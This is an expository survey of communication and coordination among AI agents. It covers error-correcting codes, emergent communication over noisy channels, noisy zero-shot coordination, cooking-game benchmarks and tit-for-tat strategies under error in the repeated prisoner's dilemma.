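Sending five signals reduces the chance of error to about 0.009. If a channel loses messages instead of flipping them, one surviving copy is enough. These figures assume that errors are independent. Repetition is no use if a single bank of fog covers every copy, so it helps to space them out.

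If two copies of a signal differ, the pilot knows one is wrong but not which. At e = 0.1 the copies agree 82% of the time, including the 1% of cases where fog has flipped both. If the pilot asks for a fresh pair whenever the two differ, the final error rate is 0.01/0.82, or about 0.012, and the lookout sends 2.4 signals on average. This is more accurate than always sending three and takes fewer signals, as long as the pilot's requests get through.

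Longer messages can use an error-correcting code, which adds bits that each depend on several bits of the message. A standard Hamming code turns four bits into seven and can correct any single flipped bit. At e = 0.1 it delivers all four bits correctly 85% of the time, compared with 66% for four unprotected bits. Sending each bit three times does slightly better, at 89%, but takes twelve bits.

None of this helps with a convention mismatch. If the lookout and pilot share a convention with probability 0.9, sending three signals instead of one raises their average success from 0.82 to 0.88, and no amount of repetition can raise it above 0.9.

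### Protecting the messages that matter most

Some misreadings do far more harm than others, so protecting every message equally is wasteful. Suppose a drone sends its base two yes/no messages, one about whether its battery is failing and one about whether it has taken a photograph. Misreading the battery message does 100 units of harm, and misreading the photograph message does 1. Each copy of a message independently has a 10% chance of being misread, and the base accepts the majority reading. If the drone sends three copies of each message, the base misreads each message with probability 0.028, so the expected harm is 0.028 × 101 = 2.83. If the drone instead sends five copies of the battery message and one of the photograph message, the total is still six copies, but the expected harm falls to 0.96.

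The base can also choose the safer reading. If it assumes the battery is failing whenever any of three copies indicates a failure, it misses only one in 1,000 real failures but raises a false alarm 27% of the time when the battery is sound. If the battery is equally likely to be sound or failing, this rule is better than a majority vote when a missed failure is more than nine times as bad as a false alarm.

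Agents can learn such priorities from the task. In *Learning-based physical layer communications for multi-agent collaboration*, Mostaani, Simeone and colleagues (2018) had two agents try to reach one corner of a four-by-four grid at the same moment. Each agent knew only its own position. At every step, each sent the other a short string of bits over a channel that flipped up to 20% of them. The pair earned a reward of 3 for arriving together, but if one arrived alone, the run ended with a reward of 1.

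In the conventional design, each agent sent its position in a standard error-correcting code and learned only how to move. In the alternative, the agents used the shared reward to learn both what to send and how to move. The conventional design did well when the channel flipped 5% of bits, but at higher rates the learned code did better after enough training. The agents had learned to send the same message from squares equally far from the goal, since their partners didn't need to tell those squares apart. They had also learned what engineers call unequal error protection, giving more distinct codes to positions that would be more harmful to confuse, so that it took more flips to turn one into another.

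The rendezvous is a weak test of communication, however. Tung, Kobus and colleagues (2021), in *Effective Communications*, point out that agents trained without messages would score higher than those using the learned code. The goal is always in the same place, so each agent can find it alone. If the agents could count their moves, they could even arrive together every time. No square is more than six moves from the goal, so both could wait and step onto it on their sixth move.

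Tung and colleagues used a task that does depend on messages. A guide sees a scout and a treasure on a grid, while the scout sees only the guide's seven-bit message and picks one of 16 moves. When the agents learned the code and the moves together, the scout found the treasure in fewer steps than when they learned the moves without noise and then sent them in a Hamming code. This advantage was larger when noise came in bursts. In one run, the scout made nearly the ideal move even though the channel had flipped three of the seven bits.

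But a planner that already knew the shortest route and sent its moves in a Hamming code did even better, so a designer who can compute a good plan may not need a learned code. It also helped somewhat to give similar moves similar codes by hand, so that an uncorrected error usually led to a move close to the intended one.

### Training with a noisy channel

Agents that invent their own messages can also learn to include redundant information. Vital and colleagues had a speaker describe a photograph to a listener, who had to pick it out from a large set. Each message had ten symbols from a vocabulary of 20. The channel blanked each symbol with a fixed probability (25%, 50% or 75% in different training runs), and the speaker was never told which symbols were lost. The agents learned only from whether the listener chose correctly. The messages had plenty of room for redundancy, because five symbols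 are enough for 3.2 million different messages and the dataset has only about a million images.

After training with 1,024 candidate photographs, the agents had these success rates on new ones:

| Blanking rate in training | Candidates in the test | Intact messages | Half the symbols blanked on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1,024 | 0.99 | 0.11 |
| 50% | 1,024 | 0.99 | 0.82 |
| 0% | 4,096 | 0.97 | 0.06 |
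| 50% | 4,096 | 0.97 | 0.68 |

To check that the messages were redundant, the researchers blanked a set number of symbols. With 4,096 candidates, agents trained at the 50% noise rate were right about 75% of the time when five of the ten symbols were missing. Agents trained without noise fell to the same accuracy after losing one symbol. They also depended heavily on the first symbol, and in some tests losing it lowered accuracy by about ten percentage points more than losing any other.

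When the agents trained with only 16 candidates, adding noise in training lowered their accuracy on intact messages from 0.39 to 0.27 in the test with 4,096 candidates. The protection was also specific to blanks, as agents trained with them did no better than the others when the researchers distorted the image data instead of the messages. Blanks are also easier to handle than flips, because the listener can see which symbols are missing.

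Agents that have trained only on a perfect channel may cope well with some kinds of noise and badly with others. Kontogiorgis and Bouroche, in *CAV Unsignalised Intersection Crossing with Unreliable Emergent Communication*, simulated up to five cars at a crossing of two one-way roads without traffic lights. Each car saw only its immediate surroundings and chose whether to advance or brake. They trained four communication systems without noise, then disturbed the messages in testing. These are the percentages of runs without a collision:

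| System | No disturbance | Random changes to message values | Some messages lost wholly or partly |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommNet | 99.8 | 99.7 | 94.9 |
| IC3Net | 99.6 | 99.5 | 98.9 |
| GA-Comm | 99.7 | 99.6 | 90.7 |
| TarMAC | 91.4 | 91.1 | 91.4 |

Small changes to the values in messages did little harm, but losing whole messages did much more. When CommNet lost 30% of its messages, collisions rose from about one run in 430 to one in 21. IC3Net may have coped better because it lets cars choose not to send a message, so its training already included missing messages. TarMAC's performance barely dropped, but it was the worst system to begin with, and a system that makes little use of messages would show the same pattern. The researchers trained each system only once, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

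Noise in training can help with convention mismatch if it stops agents from relying on a fixed code. In *Channel Randomisation Methods for Zero-Shot Communication*, Cope and Schoots built a game with three observations and five symbols. A teacher and a student first see each observation together while the teacher sends a symbol for it, much as Alice could show Bob the light and the animal at once. Then the teacher alone sees one of the three observations and sends a symbol, and the student has to identify the observation. After ordinary training, the agents ignored the demonstration and relied on codes they had already learned. With unfamiliar partners, the student was right 39% of the time, barely better than guessing.

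Cope and Schoots tried two remedies:

- **Message mutation** sometimes replaces a symbol during the demonstration with one the teacher hasn't used, so both agents have to keep track of the code as it changes. When this happened to 30% of symbols in training, success with unfamiliar partners rose to 98%. When it happened to all of them, success was only 49%, because the teacher never learned to choose a different symbol for each observation.
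- **Channel permutation** relabels all the symbols at random before each game and keeps those labels until it ends. This raised success to 96%. Training takes longer, but the designer doesn't have to reward agents specifically for following the demonstration. The student learns to read new codes, while the teacher can go on using its own.

The task was tiny, and the best mutation rate may differ in larger ones. But the result shows that an agent can learn how to pick up a convention instead of learning one particular convention.

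### Questions, read-backs and stated confidence

Agents that use ordinary language can repair a misunderstanding by talking about it. Suppose the receiver's best guess is right with probability s, and a right guess is worth D more than a wrong one. If the answer would settle the matter, a question is worth asking as long as asking it lowers the payoff by less than (1 − s)D. In the Cat and Dog game D is 20, so if Bob is 90% sure of the animal, he should ask if doing so lowers the payoff by less than 2. A good question names the possible readings, as in "Do you mean the small blue block or the large one?", because a request to repeat the message may only bring back the same ambiguous words.

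The receiver can also read the message back before acting. The read-back should state what the receiver is about to do, because repeating the exact words catches channel noise but not a disagreement about what they mean. Suppose a lit lamp means "north" to the lookout and "south" to the pilot. If the pilot radios "I see a lit lamp", the lookout will notice nothing wrong and the ferry will still hit the ice, whereas the lookout can object to "I'm turning south". One read-back is usually enough, since endless confirmations can prevent the agents from acting together.

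A sender that states its confidence lets the receiver ignore weak reports. Suppose a robot tells its partner where to find tools, and acting on a report saves ten minutes if it is right and wastes ten if it is wrong. Eight reports in ten are 95% likely to be right, and the other two are 30% likely to be right. A partner who acts on all of them saves 6.4 minutes per report on average. If the robot marks the weak ones and the partner ignores them, the average rises to 7.2. But if the robot marks two in ten at random, ignoring those lowers the average from 6.4 to 5.1.

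The designer has to check that the agents' stated confidence matches their accuracy. One way is to take past reports known to be true or false, sort them by confidence, and find the lowest cut-off above which the error rate is acceptable. Agents then send only reports above that cut-off. The designer needs to recheck the cut-off when the task changes, because a robot that judges its own reports well in one building may judge them badly in another.

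### When corrections lead to more corrections

A team doesn't always do better when its members can correct each other. *CRAFT* (Nath, VanderHoeven and Krishnaswamy, 2026) tested this with a building game. Three language-model "directors" each see only one wall of a target structure made of coloured blocks. They send messages to a builder, which sees only the blocks already in place. At each turn the builder can add a block, remove one or ask for clarification. The researchers tested 15 models as directors on 20 structures, with 20 turns per game. The builder was always GPT-4o mini, and software gave it up to five useful moves to choose from.

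The best team used Gemini 3 Flash and scored 0.675 out of 1 for how closely its structures matched the targets. Otherwise, stronger models had no clear advantage. The seven proprietary models averaged 0.387 and the eight open ones 0.525, although an automatic grader rated the proprietary models' reasoning and messages more highly. The main difference was how often the teams removed blocks:

| Directors' model | Score | Turns spent removing a block | Removals above what was needed (percentage points) |
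|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.675 | 20% | 2 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.631 | 12% | −12 |
| GPT-4o | 0.588 | 28% | 6 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 0.312 | 46% | 39 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.285 | 40% | 27 |

Nath and colleagues call the pattern in the weaker teams a correction spiral. Directors asked for removals early in the game, before there were many mistakes to correct. They could also ask for different removals at once, leaving the builder to choose between them. A needless removal can use up two turns, one to remove a good block and another to put it back. If a share r of all turns goes to such removals, only about 1 − 2r remains for progress. For GPT-4.1 Mini, that would be little more than a fifth of the game. Mistral 7B made fewer removals than the board required and still came second, so leaving some mistakes alone did less harm than correcting too much.

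The directors that made most use of what only they could see also tended to ask for more removals. A view from one side can mislead, because a block that covers two squares looks large from one wall and small from another. Across the 15 models, excess removals accounted for 61% of the variation in scores. Adding a measure of how well directors used their own view raised this only to 63%. With so few models, this suggests but doesn't prove that removals caused the low scores. The builder was also a small, older model, and a better one might have resisted bad requests or asked more useful questions.

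The quality of individual messages was a poor guide to success, since each director's reasoning and message got almost the same grades whether or not the builder then made a useful move. The difference was whether the messages together gave the builder enough information to identify a useful move. A designer should therefore check what the receiver can work out from all the messages it gets. It may also help to require evidence for a correction, such as the block's position, its present colour and the colour it should be, so that the builder can at least reject a request that misdescribes the board.

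### When talking is worse than silence

Messages can also make a team less successful than it would have been without them. Dongre and Hakkani-Tür (2026), in *Embodied Multi-Agent Coordination by Aligning World Models Through Dialogue*, had language models control a robot and a humanoid in a simulated house. The two started in different rooms and had to complete household tasks together. Only the humanoid could do things such as clean objects or fill them. In some runs they couldn't talk. In others they could, either by giving up an action to send a message or by sending messages for free. Results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet were:

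| Communication | Tasks completed | Joint decisions in which both chose the same action on the same object | Messages per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71% | 94% | 0 |
| Each message takes a turn | 53% | 1.5% | 3.8 |
| Each message takes a turn, talking encouraged | 47% | 0% | 4.2 |
| Free messages | 41% | 22% | 13.4 |
| Free messages, talking encouraged | 39% | 1.4% | 19.2 |

Talking almost eliminated duplicated work, but the agents completed fewer tasks. The same thing happened with two other models. When each message took a turn, success fell by 37 percentage points for Claude 3.5 Haiku and by 5 for Mistral Large. The turns spent on messages can't be the main reason, since messages that didn't take a turn didn't help either. Duplicated work may also have been less harmful than it seems, because an agent that did everything itself didn't depend on its partner.

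The main problem was that neither agent had seen about two-thirds of the objects they mentioned. Some were guesses about what they would find, and others were made up. When each message took a turn, the agents mentioned objects neither had seen 337 times, and objects only the sender had seen just 59 times. If every mention of an object neither had seen misled the receiver, talking would help on balance only if a useful mention helped more than 5.7 times as much as a misleading one hurt.

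Accurate messages helped the agents build a common picture of the house. Dongre and Hakkani-Tür measured how much the two agents' lists of known objects overlapped. Adding everything the agents had told each other lowered the overlap from 0.67 to 0.51, but when the researchers left out objects that neither agent had seen, the messages raised it by 0.19. Software could apply the same filter during a task by checking each message against the sender's own observations before sending it.

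Confirmations caused trouble too. In one run, both agents came to believe they had finished a task when neither had completed any of it. When messages were free, agents kept repeating nearly identical status reports. But in another run, where the agents had to put a toy pineapple next to some toy food and then move both to a shelf, talking raised the completed share of the task from one-third to 100%. All three models are old, and newer ones may invent fewer objects. A designer should still compare any talking team with a silent one, because fewer conflicts don't necessarily mean more success.

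### Free text, fixed formats and silence

Free text works best when the designer can't foresee what agents will need to tell each other. It lets them describe an unexpected obstacle, explain a plan or ask what a word means. Free text fails when a message sounds complete but leaves out a necessary detail. In CRAFT, the most common error was putting a block on the wrong layer. Even Gemini 3 Flash's teams often had trouble with large blocks, because the messages didn't make clear to the builder which second square the block should cover.

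For requests that come up often, a fixed format can make such gaps obvious. A director might have to fill in

place(colour = blue, size = large, from = A1, to = A2, layer = 2).

Software can reject this request if a field is empty, if the squares aren't adjacent or if nothing supports the block. The receiver can also run it as a command without interpreting a sentence. But a request can pass every check and still be wrong. If one agent counts layers from 0 and the other from 1, they will read "layer = 2" as different layers. The format should therefore define its units and numbering, and include a free-text field for anything the designer didn't anticipate.

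Silence is best when the partner already knows what the sender would say, or when the sender is too unsure for the message to be useful. It fails when the partner can't tell a deliberate silence from a lost message. Suppose a driverless car needs to stop at 5% of crossings and the channel loses 1% of messages. If silence means "go", the car will wrongly drive on at one crossing in 2,000. If silence means "stop" and the car needs a message to go, it will stop needlessly at about one crossing in 105, but a lost message will never cause it to drive on when it should stop.

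## Training agents that see different versions of the task

A clear message can still mislead if the agents have different descriptions of the task. Suppose two rescue robots agree on what "go in by the north door" means, but one robot's map shows the door open and the other's shows it blocked. Research on zero-shot coordination normally excludes such cases by assuming that the task is common knowledge. In practice, every designer must train with an exact copy of the same simulator, which is hard to arrange between firms that have never been in contact. Anwar, Wan and colleagues dropped this assumption in *Noisy ZSC* (2023), and Anwar and colleagues developed the idea further in 2024.

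### One true task and several private copies

In noisy zero-shot coordination, the true task E is drawn from a distribution P(E). Each possible task is a complete Dec-POMDP, with its own rewards, observations and rules for how the world changes. Each agent i receives a private copy Eᵢ, which is E with random errors. The agent's noise model, Pᵢ(Eᵢ | E), gives the probability of each possible copy. Agents see only their own copies, but they act in E and earn its rewards.

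P(E) and all the noise models are common knowledge. For the robots, P(E) might describe how often earthquakes block each kind of door, and a noise model might describe how often one maker's sensors miss a blockage. The global game between the two delivery firms with the shared depot was a small problem of this kind, in which the copies differed in only one payoff.

### Turning it into an ordinary problem

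Anwar and colleagues show that this problem reduces to ordinary zero-shot coordination. They build one large Dec-POMDP that contains every possible task:

1. Add the true task to the hidden state. If s is the state of the world, the new state is (s, E).
2. At the start, draw E from P(E), and draw s from that task's starting states.
3. At each step, change s by the rules of E and leave E as it is. The probability of moving from (s, E) to (s′, E′) is T_E(s′ | s, a) if E′ = E, and 0 otherwise.
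4. Add each agent's private copy to what it observes, so that agent i sees (oᵢ, Eᵢ) instead of oᵢ.
5. Pay the reward of the true task, R_E(s, a).

Every part of the large task is common knowledge, so the task itself is too. Uncertainty about the task has become uncertainty about the state, which agents in a Dec-POMDP already have to handle. They start with a belief about E based on their copies and revise it as they see what happens.

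Each copy has to stay the same throughout the task, because an agent that got a fresh copy at every step could average out the errors and work out E. The simplest way to keep the copies fixed is to store them in the hidden state as well. If the possible tasks have different sets of states, the large task must also include all of their states, because a shorter list would reveal which task is the true one.

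If there are 1,000 possible tasks with 100 states each, and two agents that could each receive any of 1,000 copies, the large task has 100 billion states. Designers therefore train agents on random samples of tasks and copies instead of listing them all.

### Fixed and varied noise in training

Training looks for a policy π₁ that maximizes

E[J(π₁(E₁), π₂(E₂), E)],

where the average runs over true tasks, copies and the partner's possible policies π₂. Each policy acts on its own copy, but the return J comes from the true task. An agent trained this way learns how far to trust its copy.

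Anwar and colleagues adapted two existing methods. Noisy other-play applies other-play to the large task, so agents can't rely on arbitrary labels. Noisy population training produces a varied group of agents, then trains a new agent to work with all of them, giving it the most practice with the hardest partners. To get variety, they trained eight agents separately and gave a small bonus for actions that the group rarely took. They also had to start training without noise and add it gradually, because otherwise the agents never learned to coordinate well.

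Both methods can use a fixed noise model, but a "meta" version also varies the noise level. In the lever games described below, it draws each agent's level at random between 0 and 5 before drawing the copies, so an agent practises with some partners that see the task better than it does and some that see it worse.

### How far to trust a high reading

The simplest test is a noisy version of the game in which two strangers each pull a lever. There are three levers, and the true reward of each comes from a normal distribution with mean 5 and standard deviation 2. Both agents earn a lever's true reward if they both pull it, and they lose 2 if they pull different levers. Each sees the rewards with its own random errors, as in this example:

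| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 4.6 | 6.0 | 3.9 |
| First agent's copy | 4.4 | 7.0 | 3.5 |
| Second agent's copy | 2.5 | 5.0 | 5.6 |

If both follow their copies, the first agent pulls the middle lever and the second pulls the right one. They lose 2, although they would have gained 6 with the middle lever.

Very high readings are usually too high, because few levers are worth that much. If the errors have standard deviation σ, the best estimate of a lever's reward after a reading of x is

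5 + (x − 5) × 4/(4 + σ²).

The 4 is the variance of the true rewards (2²). With σ = 2, an agent should give its reading half the weight, so a reading of 9 suggests a reward of 7. With σ = 5, the weight is only 4/29 and the estimate is about 5.55. The table also gives the results if both agents have the same noise level and each pulls the lever with its highest reading:

| Noise σ | Estimate after a reading of 9 | Chance of pulling the same lever | Average payoff |
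|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 100% | 6.69 |
| 1 | 8.2 | 71% | 4.27 |
| 2 | 7 | 53% | 2.69 |
| 5 | 5.55 | 38% | 1.13 |

If the agents could agree beforehand to pull the left lever whatever their readings, they would average 5. In every row except the first, this is better than following their readings. Noisy other-play can't find this plan because it reshuffles the levers' labels. Designers who had never spoken couldn't have agreed on it either.

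Discounting pulls the readings for all three levers towards 5 by the same factor, so it doesn't change which of them looks best. It can change the choice when another lever's payoff is known. Suppose both agents know that a fourth lever pays exactly 6, and one agent has a reading of 9 for one of the first three. If σ = 5, that lever is worth less than 6 even if the partner is certain to pull it. If σ = 2, it is worth about 7, but because a mismatch carries a penalty of 2, the agent should pull it only if the partner is at least 89% likely to do the same.

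### Following the better-informed partner

In a single round, the agents can't learn anything from each other, so varying the noise in training made little difference. In a longer version, they play 16 rounds with the same levers, and after each round they see which lever the other pulled.

Suppose one agent sees the true rewards and the other's readings of them are noisy, with σ = 5. If both always pull the lever with their own highest reading, they earn about 36 on average over the 16 rounds. If the second agent copies the first from round two onwards, they earn about 103, nearly as much as the 107 they would earn if both saw the true rewards. If both had σ = 5 and one copied the other, they would earn only about 86.

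Anwar and colleagues' agents behaved much like this when trained with varied noise. When one agent had σ = 0 and its partner σ = 5, the pair did about as well as if both had seen the true rewards. Agents trained with fixed noise coordinated well with strangers whose noise matched their own training noise. But if one agent saw the rewards better than the other, the pair did only as well as if both had the worse view, and some of these pairs were still pulling different levers in the last round. Agents trained by ordinary self-play generally did badly with strangers.

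When agents are equally well informed, they need another way to decide who follows. If both copy the other's last move after a mismatch, they will swap levers forever. Instead, each can toss a coin after every mismatch to decide whether to switch, and both can stay put once they match.

The researchers also tested two more complicated tasks:

- **Searching for mines.** Two agents explore an eight-by-eight grid and see only the squares next to them. One mine, always in the same place, pays 1. Three others, in random places, pay 10, 10 and 20 on average, but both agents must reach a mine to collect from it. A key in a distant corner triples later rewards. Some agents move at every step and others only at every fourth step, and neither knows its partner's speed.
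- **Staying in view.** Two agents stand on opposite sides of a barrier. They earn a reward if they occupy matching squares and each correctly names the other's secret token, which changes at every step. Average rewards rise from 4 beside the barrier to 24 at the far ends, but an agent too far away can't see its partner's token. Each agent has only a noisy estimate of how far the other can see.

The second task shows why an agent needs to know its partner's view as well as its own. If one agent sees only two columns ahead, both should stay beside the barrier, even if the other can see the whole grid. At the far end, the short-sighted agent would have to guess among nine possible tokens. With a penalty of 1 for each failure, they would average only about 1.8.

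Varied training helped in both tasks, although the agents searching for mines still sometimes failed to coordinate by the end. Slow agents that had trained with faster partners also did better with other slow agents. Their faster partners had led them to explore more, so they learned to use richer mines when they happened to see them.

Varied training has little benefit if only one of the designers uses it, because an agent with good information can't lead a partner that hasn't learned to follow. An agent trained with varied noise and one trained with fixed noise did hardly better together than two trained with fixed noise.

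Coordination in the repeated lever game also declined as the researchers increased the number of agents, up to five, and it usually declined faster when there was noise. Without noise, every agent can see which lever is best, so the decline in that case must come from difficulties in training. Most of these comparisons used only two or three agents for each noise setting, so the broad patterns are more reliable than small differences.

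### How much common knowledge remains

Agents trained with Anwar and colleagues' method don't need common knowledge of the task, but they do need common knowledge of P(E) and the noise models. Anwar and colleagues present the method as breaking the common knowledge assumption, though it is more accurate to say that it changes what must be common knowledge. A designer who isn't sure of a partner's noise model can use a distribution over noise models instead, but then that distribution has to be common knowledge.

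This is still useful, because firms can share general facts more easily than exact simulators. A robot maker can publish how often its sensors miss a blocked door without releasing its mapping software. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* already assumes that designers can agree on a learning algorithm. The noisy version requires designers to agree on slightly more about the world but much less about the task.

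The researchers also tested what happens when these shared facts are wrong. In one test, each agent in the repeated lever game knew its own noise level but had only a rough estimate of its partner's, with an error of standard deviation 0.5 or 2. Agents trained with varied noise still coordinated well. In a second test, the designers didn't know how common different rewards were, so they trained their agents as if all rewards were equally likely. These agents pulled the same lever about as often as those trained on the true distribution, but the researchers warn that this may depend on how closely the assumed distribution resembles the true one.

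These checks don't cover errors that push both agents in the same direction. Suppose two firms each overrate their own sensors, so each agent thinks it is better informed and waits for the other to follow. If both actually have σ = 2, they have a 47% chance of pulling different levers in the first round. If they do and neither switches, they lose 2 in every round, or 32 in all. Designers could guard against this by having an agent reconsider, after a few mismatches, which of them should lead.

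### Kitchens with a hidden recipe

The reduction turns a hidden task into part of the hidden state, so better training for partial observability should also help agents that see different versions of the task. A common test is OvercookedV2, a version of Overcooked with hidden recipes. Gessler and colleagues built it after finding that agents in the original game failed mostly because they faced unfamiliar situations.

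The researchers illustrate this kind of failure with a version of Cat and Dog in which Alice presses any of several buttons. Each button lights an even-numbered bulb for one animal and an odd-numbered bulb for the other, so Bob can always tell which animal it is. Agents trained by self-play still failed with unfamiliar partners, because they had learned to read only the bulbs their own partners used. A Bob trained with an Alice who pressed buttons at random succeeded with every partner.

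In OvercookedV2, each cook sees only nearby squares, and the recipe changes at random. In the hardest layouts, only one cook can see the recipe. These layouts come in three kinds, which differ in how the other cook can learn it. In Grounded Coordination, the informed cook can give up some reward to display the recipe, much as Alice can give up some to remove the wall. In Test-Time Protocol Formation, the cooks learn only whether a delivery was correct, so they have to work out a code as they play. In Demo Cook, the second cook has to infer the recipe from the ingredients its partner uses.

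Gessler and colleagues tested four training methods. In 2026, Chirra and colleagues ran the same layouts with programs written by language models. These are the average cross-play scores:

| Layout | Ordinary self-play | Best of the four 2025 methods | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded Coordination, simple | −55 | 46 | 137 | 134 |
| Grounded Coordination, ring | −12 | 6 | 150 | 130 |
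| Test-Time Protocol Formation, simple | −81 | 6 | 155 | 172 |
| Test-Time Protocol Formation, wide | −30 | 23 | 177 | 218 |
| Demo Cook, simple | 36 | 112 | 191 | 196 |
| Demo Cook, wide | 40 | 62 | 211 | 203 |

The best 2025 method in the first four layouts was fictitious co-play, which trains an agent to work with a group of self-play agents and earlier versions of them. But it sometimes did badly even with its own training partner. In the simple Test-Time layout, its self-play score was 35, compared with 145 for ordinary self-play.

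The language models had up to two hours to write each program and were told to make it work with independently written partners. Programs by different models also worked together, and their cross-play scores were higher than those of the best earlier methods on every layout tested, though weaker models did less well.

Some of this success could come from descriptions of the game in the models' training data. Both Claude models tested could name all six layouts, though neither could reconstruct any of them exactly. GPT-6 Astra couldn't name any, and its programs still beat every earlier method. Programs also did well on two new layouts that Chirra and colleagues designed, so memorization is unlikely to explain most of the result.

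Each model received the instructions in slightly different words. This makes the test more realistic, since Hayler and colleagues found that wording alone can change how a model plays. But every version accurately described the same kitchen, so the results don't show how the models would perform if, for example, one version put the onions where another put the plates.

How an agent represents what it sees can also create conventions. Gessler and colleagues placed each cook's view on a map of the whole kitchen, and other-play scored 47 in cross-play on the simple Demo Cook layout. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* replaced the map with a view centred on the cook, and the score rose to 117. With the map, the cooks had developed conventions tied to fixed places in the kitchen. Swapping the ingredients' labels couldn't remove these conventions.

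The paper's own method raised the score to 132 by showing each cook where its partner's attention was. During training, it also rewarded each cook for attending to the objects its partner would soon focus on. The benefit was limited because the cooks' views overlapped for only about 262 of the 400 steps. To use the method, both designers would also have to build agents that share their attention in the same format.

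### When the partner moves out of view

An agent may know the task well but not where its partner is. Yang, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner*, studied this in a cooking game where each cook sees only a seven-by-seven area around itself. Their agent, PIP, continually estimates its partner's location and next action.

In training, PIP compares these estimates with records of what the partner actually did, but when it plays, it has only its own observations. Because PIP can't know a hidden partner's exact location, the training target gives some probability to every place the partner could have reached since PIP last saw it.

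The researchers also improved the simulated partners that PIP trains with. Two partners that behave differently only when out of sight can look the same from one cook's limited view, so a model trained on such views may treat them as the same partner. They therefore first trained a "teacher" model on both cooks' views together, then trained a "student" model that saw only one view to make the same distinctions.

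With 12 unfamiliar partners on each layout, PIP scored 249 in an open kitchen, compared with 166 for the best earlier method. In a ring-shaped kitchen, the scores were 126 and 77. In a layout where the cooks depend heavily on each other, they were 25 and 24, too close to show a real difference. The baseline scored 163 in the open kitchen. Adding only the better practice partners raised this to 182, adding only the estimates raised it to 183, and adding both raised it to 249.

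When the researchers switched off the estimates, PIP's score fell most with the quarter of partners it saw least. In a separate test with 66 people, participants scored higher with PIP than with two earlier agents and most often ranked it easiest to work with.

### Partners trained for different rewards

The closest later work to noisy zero-shot coordination concerns agents that have the same goal but learned it from different rewards. For example, two carmakers might both train cars to reach a destination but weight speed and safety differently. Designers also often use reward shaping, which gives agents extra points for useful steps such as picking up a dish, because an agent that earns points only for finished meals learns slowly.

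Powell, Yu and Tokekar (2026), in *Zero Shot Coordination for Sparse Reward Tasks with Diverse Reward Shapings*, trained ten agents in Overcooked, each with different weights for these steps. At every move, the ten vote and the most popular action wins. The researchers then paired this combined agent with partners that had learned from other, randomly chosen weights. On one layout, the scores for finished meals were:

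| Agent | Score |
|---|---|
| One agent with the standard weights | 20.6 |
| Ten agents with the standard weights, voting | 67.4 |
| Ten agents with random weights, voting | 85.6 |
| Ten agents with weights spread evenly over the range, voting | 131.4 |

Voting alone accounts for about 42% of the total improvement, and varied weights account for the rest. Random weights did less well, perhaps because several of the ten can end up nearly identical. Across the three layouts tested, the best way of choosing weights beat ten voting agents with the standard weights by 64% to 119%.

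This method is simpler than noisy zero-shot coordination because the designer doesn't have to specify how each partner's version of the task differs from the true one. But the agents don't learn during play which weights their partner uses, so they can't decide to follow a better-informed partner.

Two other approaches prepare agents for unfamiliar tasks or teams. In *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) trained agents on many tasks from software that can generate billions of solvable ones. These agents worked better with people than agents from competing methods. The researchers attribute this to general norms of cooperation. *RecBayes* (2025) proposes a way for an agent joining an established team to identify the team and its task without access to the full state or its teammates' actions, even in training.

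## Responding when a partner seems to have defected

Training can't prevent every failure, so an agent also needs a rule for what to do when a partner seems to have let it down. Suppose Alice and Bob run delivery firms on opposite sides of a town and agree to carry each other's parcels. One evening, Alice's records list hers as undelivered. Bob's van may have broken down (an execution error), her tracking system may have missed the delivery (a perception error), or Bob may have decided to save himself the trip. She has to choose whether to carry his parcels tomorrow without knowing which happened.

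### The repeated prisoner's dilemma

The standard model of this situation is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Alice's payoffs are:

| | Bob cooperates | Bob defects |
|---|---|---|
| Alice cooperates | 3 | 0 |
| Alice defects | 5 | 1 |

Bob's payoffs mirror hers. Each earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but if both defect they earn 1 each instead of 3.

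Cooperation can be the better choice if the game repeats. Suppose there are no errors, and each player defects forever once the other has defected. A player who defects gains 2 at once but loses 2 in every later round. Cooperating is at least as good if the players expect at least one more round on average, which means the chance of another round is at least one half.

If an agent threatens to stop cooperating permanently after one defection, a single accident mistaken for defection, such as a van breaking down, ends the partnership. Tit-for-tat is a milder strategy that cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's last move.

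### How one error becomes a feud

Tit-for-tat still handles errors badly. Suppose both players use it and Alice fails to cooperate in round 2 because her van breaks down. Bob retaliates in round 3, while Alice cooperates because he did in round 2. In round 4 she retaliates and he cooperates. They keep taking turns to defect, and each averages 2.5 points a round. A second error could either restore cooperation or leave both of them defecting.

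Over many rounds the average falls to 2.25, however rare the errors are. To see why, let c be the probability that Alice cooperates in some round, and let e be the probability that an error flips a move. Bob copies her in the next round, so he cooperates with probability

c′ = (1 − e)c + e(1 − c), which means that c′ − ½ = (1 − 2e)(c − ½).

Each round of copying brings the probability closer to one half. The two players' moves in any one round trace back through separate chains of copying, so they are independent. All four outcomes therefore become equally likely, and the average payoff is (3 + 0 + 5 + 1)/4 = 2.25. *Equal Pay for all Prisoners / The Logic of Contrition* (Boerlijst, Nowak and Sigmund, 1997) gives the same result.

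Rarer errors only delay the decline. With e = 0.01, the expected payoff is about 2.90 in round 10 and 2.38 in round 100. The calculation assumes that errors turn defection into cooperation as often as the reverse. Broken-down vans only cause missed deliveries, however, and if all errors turned cooperation into defection, the players would eventually defect in every round.

### Three ways to end it

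Generous tit-for-tat always cooperates after the partner cooperates, and after a defection it still cooperates with probability g. If g is too high, a partner can profit from defecting. Suppose Bob defects once and then cooperates again. He gains 2 in the first round. In the next, Alice cooperates with probability g, so he expects 3g instead of 3. The defection doesn't pay as long as

2 ≤ 3(1 − g), or g ≤ 1/3.

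If Bob always defects, he averages 5g + (1 − g) = 1 + 4g, which is at most 3 when g is at most 1/2. The limit of 1/3 is therefore stricter, and Boerlijst and colleagues also use it. Frequent errors lower the limit because they can hide a deliberate defection or cancel the retaliation. If errors flip 10% of moves, the limit falls to about 0.23.

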